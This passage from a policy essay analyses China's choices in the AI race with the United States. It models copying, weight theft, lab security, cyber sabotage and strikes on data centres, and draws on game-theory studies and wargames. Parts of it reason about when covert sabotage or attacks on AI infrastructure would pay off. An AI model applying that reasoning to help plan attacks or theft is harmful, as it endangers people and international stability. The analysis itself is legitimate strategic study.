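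Hackers inside an American laboratory would have to choose between theft and sabotage, since sabotage might expose them. In the earlier examples, a theft every six months more than halved China's average lag, while sabotaging the leading laboratory delayed the frontier by only two months. Chinese intelligence would usually do better to stay hidden and continue copying models, unless China had too few chips to use them.

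Threatening sabotage also makes it harder for China to follow the frontier. Mutual assured AI malfunction works only if Washington knows that China would sabotage an American bid for dominance. But if Washington knew this, it would probably tighten security at American laboratories and restrict access to their models. A government that mainly wants to copy therefore has good reason not to make such threats.

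### If American laboratories slowed down

Americans who oppose a slowdown often argue that China would take the lead. The outcome depends on how fast Chinese laboratories could advance with nothing new to copy.

Call that speed *s*, as a share of the present American speed. Suppose Chinese laboratories get the rest of their progress by copying, and copy faster when there is more to copy. The gap settles where their own discoveries and their copying together match the American pace. Today that gap is about seven months. If the Americans slow to a share *v* of their present speed, the gap eventually becomes

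7 × (*v* − *s*) / (1 − *s*),

measured in months of progress at today's pace. If *v* is smaller than *s*, China overtakes.

| China's speed without copying (*s*) | Gap if the US slows to 75% | Gap if the US slows to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 3.5 months | None |
| 80% | China overtakes | China overtakes |

If the United States slowed down, a Chinese industry that depends heavily on copying would get closer and then slow down too. But one that could manage 80% of America's original pace by itself would eventually pass an American industry that had slowed by a quarter.

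Nobody has measured *s*. Moonshot's published technique and DeepSeek's experiments with reinforcement learning show that Chinese researchers make useful discoveries themselves. But eight months after OpenAI released o3, no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch AI's index. The shortage of chips could explain that just as well as a shortage of ideas.

The best test of whether China is following or could lead would be a long period without a better American model. If Chinese models rose to the American level and stalled there, that would suggest they had been following. If they kept improving at the same rate, China could probably lead. The gap on Epoch AI's index shrank to about three points in January 2025 and then widened again, which looks a little like stalling, but three points is within the usual error of the scores.

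The effect of an American slowdown also depends on what the Americans slow down. If they stopped adding chips while China's stock doubled each year, China would close a fivefold gap in about 2.3 years (ln 5 / ln 2). A six-month pause would only cut the gap to about 3.5-fold. If American companies instead held back their models but continued their research, their lead would grow, and from Beijing this could look much like a real slowdown. Without some way to check which was happening, China's leaders might suspect a trick and speed up their own work.

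Rendall and colleagues observe that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, China's government may not treat an American pause as its chance to win, though Chinese companies would still welcome the opportunity to catch up with their competitors.

### Whether secrecy makes an attack more likely

Better security at American laboratories would put China further behind and hide how close the Americans were to superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that rivals who couldn't judge each other's progress would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and might end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The essay raises this as an objection to mutual assured AI malfunction, but it applies whenever a government has to guess what a rival is building.

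The opposing argument is that security makes both governments less likely to attack. China gains nothing from cyberattacks that fail, and an American president who is confident that China can't steal the best models has less reason to attack Chinese data centres. American companies with a safer lead can also spend longer on testing.

Both arguments can be right, depending on how worried Beijing already is. In an earlier example, sabotage broke even when *p* was 25%, and domination followed 70% of the time when an American company was close to superintelligence. Beijing would therefore need to be about 36% sure that a company was close for sabotage to break even. Suppose good Chinese sources raise the alarm 80% of the time when a company is close, and better American security cuts that to 30%. With either level of security, they also raise it 10% of the time when no company is close.

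| Beijing's estimate beforehand | Chinese sources | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | 47% | 2% |
| 10% | Poor | 25% | 8% |
| 50% | Good | 89% | 18% |
| 50% | Poor | 75% | 44% |

A sceptical government with good sources would attack after an alarm, because 47% is above the 36% threshold. With poor sources it wouldn't attack at all. A government that was already frightened would wait for an alarm before attacking if its sources were good. If they were poor, it would attack even without one, because the absence of an alarm would no longer reassure it.

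China's present leaders seem closer to the sceptical case, so better American security probably makes an attack less likely for now. That effect could reverse if they became convinced that superintelligence was near. American laboratories can't delay until they know which case applies, because the strongest protection takes years to build.

One compromise would be to guard the weights and methods closely but tell Beijing how well the strongest unreleased models perform on agreed tests. The scores would help Chinese developers a little by showing them what is possible, but that seems a much smaller drawback than leaving the laboratories open to foreign spies, as Delaney suggests. For China to believe the scores, someone it trusted would need to watch the tests.

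### The danger of being a close second

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one, so the length of China's lag affects its risk of being attacked. The safest lags are probably very short or very long. Suppose the United States gets AGI first and needs six months to prepare an attack on Chinese data centres. If China were two months behind, it would have its own AGI before the attack was ready. If it were five years behind, Washington would have no reason to hurry. But if it were seven months behind, the United States would have a month when it was ready to attack and still had a monopoly to protect.

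Preparing in advance would lengthen that month. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends some preparation of this kind. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. One of its nine recommendations is a simulation in which American policymakers would work out when and how they might keep China from reaching AGI.

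The measures Stokes wants studied include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has finished its system. At an online event in September, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such steps. The arms analyst William Hartung replied that attacking data centres over what they might be used for in future would be reckless.

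Stokes proposes studying when intervention might make sense, and he isn't speaking for the government, though this may reassure Chinese military planners less than American readers. Some accounts make his proposal sound like a call for war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says it suggests strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first.

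Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. He argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not always work. He also finds that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, doesn't have AGI as its guiding aim and may never have it. If he is right on both points, Washington would risk nuclear war over a moderate danger that China may not be trying to create.

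The report also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The United States would then have the same problem China has now as the follower, because bombing its rival's data centres might destroy the technology its spies hoped to copy.

China could respond to such planning by hiding its best work, spreading its data centres out and publishing less. If they published less, Chinese laboratories would learn less from one another, and the best public evidence that Beijing isn't racing for superintelligence would disappear. Publishing more could also protect China, because destroying the data centres that trained a model can't restore an American monopoly once the model's weights are on thousands of computers around the world. China would still lose the chips it needed to use the model at scale.

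### What formal models say about racing

Game theory helps show how cheap copying affects the race. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them develops AGI and gets a payoff *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of developing it, but a careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance *x* of less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of greater risks such as misuse, loss of control or war.

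A country gains from accelerating against a careful rival if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 30% and *c* is 8. The left side is 12, so accelerating is worthwhile. If both countries are careful, they get 70 each. If one accelerates, it gets 74 and the other gets 50. If both accelerate, they get 62 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had been careful.

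If *c* is 20 instead, accelerating against a careful rival brings only 62, so two careful countries have no reason to change. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which the countries need trust and a way to check each other's behaviour. Katzke and Futerman similarly call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is over how large the shared danger is compared with the prize for being first, and game theory can't settle that.

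Abraham and colleagues leave modelling a separate advantage for the second country to future work, but their formula can represent easy copying as a higher *B*. If *B* rises from 40 to 80 in the first example, the gain from accelerating falls from 12 to 4, which is less than the risk of 8, so two careful countries would have no reason to speed up. If American security stopped China from copying, *B* would fall again and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Easy copying also lowers the reward for discovery, so American companies might invest less, an effect the model leaves out.

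In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Careful development is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off. With the first set of numbers, if there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a country with a careful rival has to earn only 0.44 more per round by being careful than by accelerating. If the chance is 80%, it has to earn 16 more. This suggests that an agreement would be easier to keep if the two countries reached it well before AGI seemed imminent.

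Like the earlier report, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researcher Philip Root (2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but it adds sabotage. Economic growth is highest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

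The two RAND studies reach different conclusions about repeated interaction. Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation, because if a country accelerates today, its rival may never show restraint again. In Root's model, repetition makes competition worse. A country can credibly threaten to punish a rival later only if it expects to still be able to, so repetition may do little good if one country could be disabled first. Whether China expects to keep that ability is probably also the main practical difference between a race in which it can keep following and one in which it fears a decisive American lead.

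Both studies treat each country as a single player. But in China, the engineers who distil a model, the spies who steal one and the leaders who could order an attack have different aims. A company may keep copying models regardless of which equilibrium its government prefers.

### What players do in simulated races

Role-playing games allow more kinds of behaviour than equations do. The largest collection of results comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. The teams divide their research effort among technologies and choose up to two other actions, which they can keep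 secret. A facilitator decides the results, partly with dice.

The players used nearly every option open to China. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the side that was behind, whether Chinese or American, attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese teams seized the island's chip factories. Such disruption slowed AI without stopping it, which agrees with the strike model's estimates.

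Copying and attacking sometimes happened in quick succession. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a successful theft on the last turn could erase the research leader's advantage. This often led to attacks or hurried negotiations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power, perhaps because teams did it in secret. This gives some support to the worry that hidden progress is dangerous.

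Few games produced an agreement to slow AI or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity tried to cheat. No team delayed its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The best outcomes came from early recognition of the danger, years of building trust, and treaties with strict verification.

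These results are not reliable forecasts. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then wrote the study. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or AI governance or were training to, and the conference games all took place at effective altruism meetings, where fear of advanced AI is common. The rules also make governments fall behind technology companies unless they act early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually fell behind.

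Because the game ends, a team that starts a war on the last turn doesn't have to live with the retaliation, as a real government would. The frequency of attacks on the leader is therefore weak evidence of how often China would attack. But people who know the subject quickly think of attacking when they are put in second place, so real planners have presumably thought of it too.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of RAND's exercises about the day after AGI appears. Participants who thought that AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, and their plans would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. A vague definition could therefore affect a decision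 about war, and bypassing the normal procedures would leave less time to notice any mistake.

### Whether automated research is widening the lead

China's best option depends heavily on whether AI systems that do AI research are increasing the American lead. If they are, China's lag in months should grow even if the ratio of American to Chinese chips stays the same.

Public tests showed no such trend up to July 2026. The CAISI and UK AISI results described earlier suggest, if anything, that the lag was getting shorter. Graylin claims the overall gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. That is probably too optimistic about China, since the government tests found larger gaps, but it also points to a shrinking lag.

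These tests can't rule out a growing American lead inside the laboratories. American companies already use their models for much of their programming, and may have stronger systems that outsiders can't test. Newer American models may also have reopened the gap since July. Most claims about how much AI speeds up research come from the companies that sell it.

The American lead may not grow even if AI does more of the research. Chinese laboratories can use AI in the same way a few months later, and researchers everywhere still have to wait for experiments on scarce chips. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one country could break away only if it made a breakthrough it could defend, and such a breakthrough may not exist. Graylin adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. That is still about seven times China's present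 lag in AI.

A growing Chinese lag on several independent tests would be evidence that the United States was breaking away, if American models were also improving faster and faster and Chinese laboratories could no longer reproduce them. A single impressive American release wouldn't be enough, because the frontier has always moved in jumps.

### Four situations and China's best option in each

The lag formula can be used to estimate the combined effect of secrecy and automated research. Suppose the United States has five times as many chips as China, and new methods take three months to reach China if knowledge keeps flowing and a year if it doesn't. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year without automated research and 30 times as efficient with it. The table gives the resulting gaps in months of progress at today's pace.

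| | Automated research doesn't widen the lead | Automated research widens the lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge keeps flowing** | 8 months behind: follow openly and put AI to use | 11 months behind: follow faster, with more espionage |
| **Knowledge stops flowing** | 12 months behind: build up domestic research and chip production | 22 months behind: seek limits on both countries, with covert sabotage as a last resort |

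Automated research adds three months to the gap if knowledge flows between the two countries and ten months if it doesn't. The formula probably understates the difference, because it assumes that both countries benefit equally once a method reaches them. But the United States would have more chips to run automated researchers.

Following is clearly the best option in the top left cell of the table. The gap is tolerable, the United States pays for most of the discoveries, and China can use its chips in factories and services. Sabotage would put all this at risk to delay models that China could soon match anyway. The evidence up to July 2026 places China in this cell.

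If automated research widens the American lead but knowledge still spreads to China, espionage becomes much more valuable, because a stolen model can help build the next one. China would also need more chips to run the stolen model, so it might accept American chips that it now turns away. Attacking still makes little sense while copying works. The main risk is that repeated thefts would lead the United States to tighten security, which would put China in the worst of the four situations.

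If knowledge stops flowing but automated research changes little, China would be about a year behind. It would have to pay for more of its own failed experiments, and it might offer minerals in exchange for chips. An attack would be a poor choice here too, because the American lead would be growing slowly or not at all, and China could still hope to reduce it.

The bottom-right case is the only one in which sabotage might be China's best remaining choice. There, copying no longer works, and the gap is nearly two years of progress at today's pace. Even then, Beijing should first try to agree on limits and protect its nuclear weapons against a disarming strike. If Fearon is right that AI can't cancel nuclear deterrence, protecting those weapons might be enough. Sabotage would be worthwhile only if deterrence seemed likely to fail and China could slow several American companies at once. Missile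 strikes would delay the Americans longer but carry a far greater risk of nuclear war.

China would find an agreement hardest to get when it needed one most. If the United States were two years ahead and moving quickly, it would have little reason to accept limits unless it feared losing control of its own systems. China can offer more while it is close behind, because its restraint is then worth something to Washington. If Beijing thinks there is a serious chance that following will stop working, it should negotiate before that happens.
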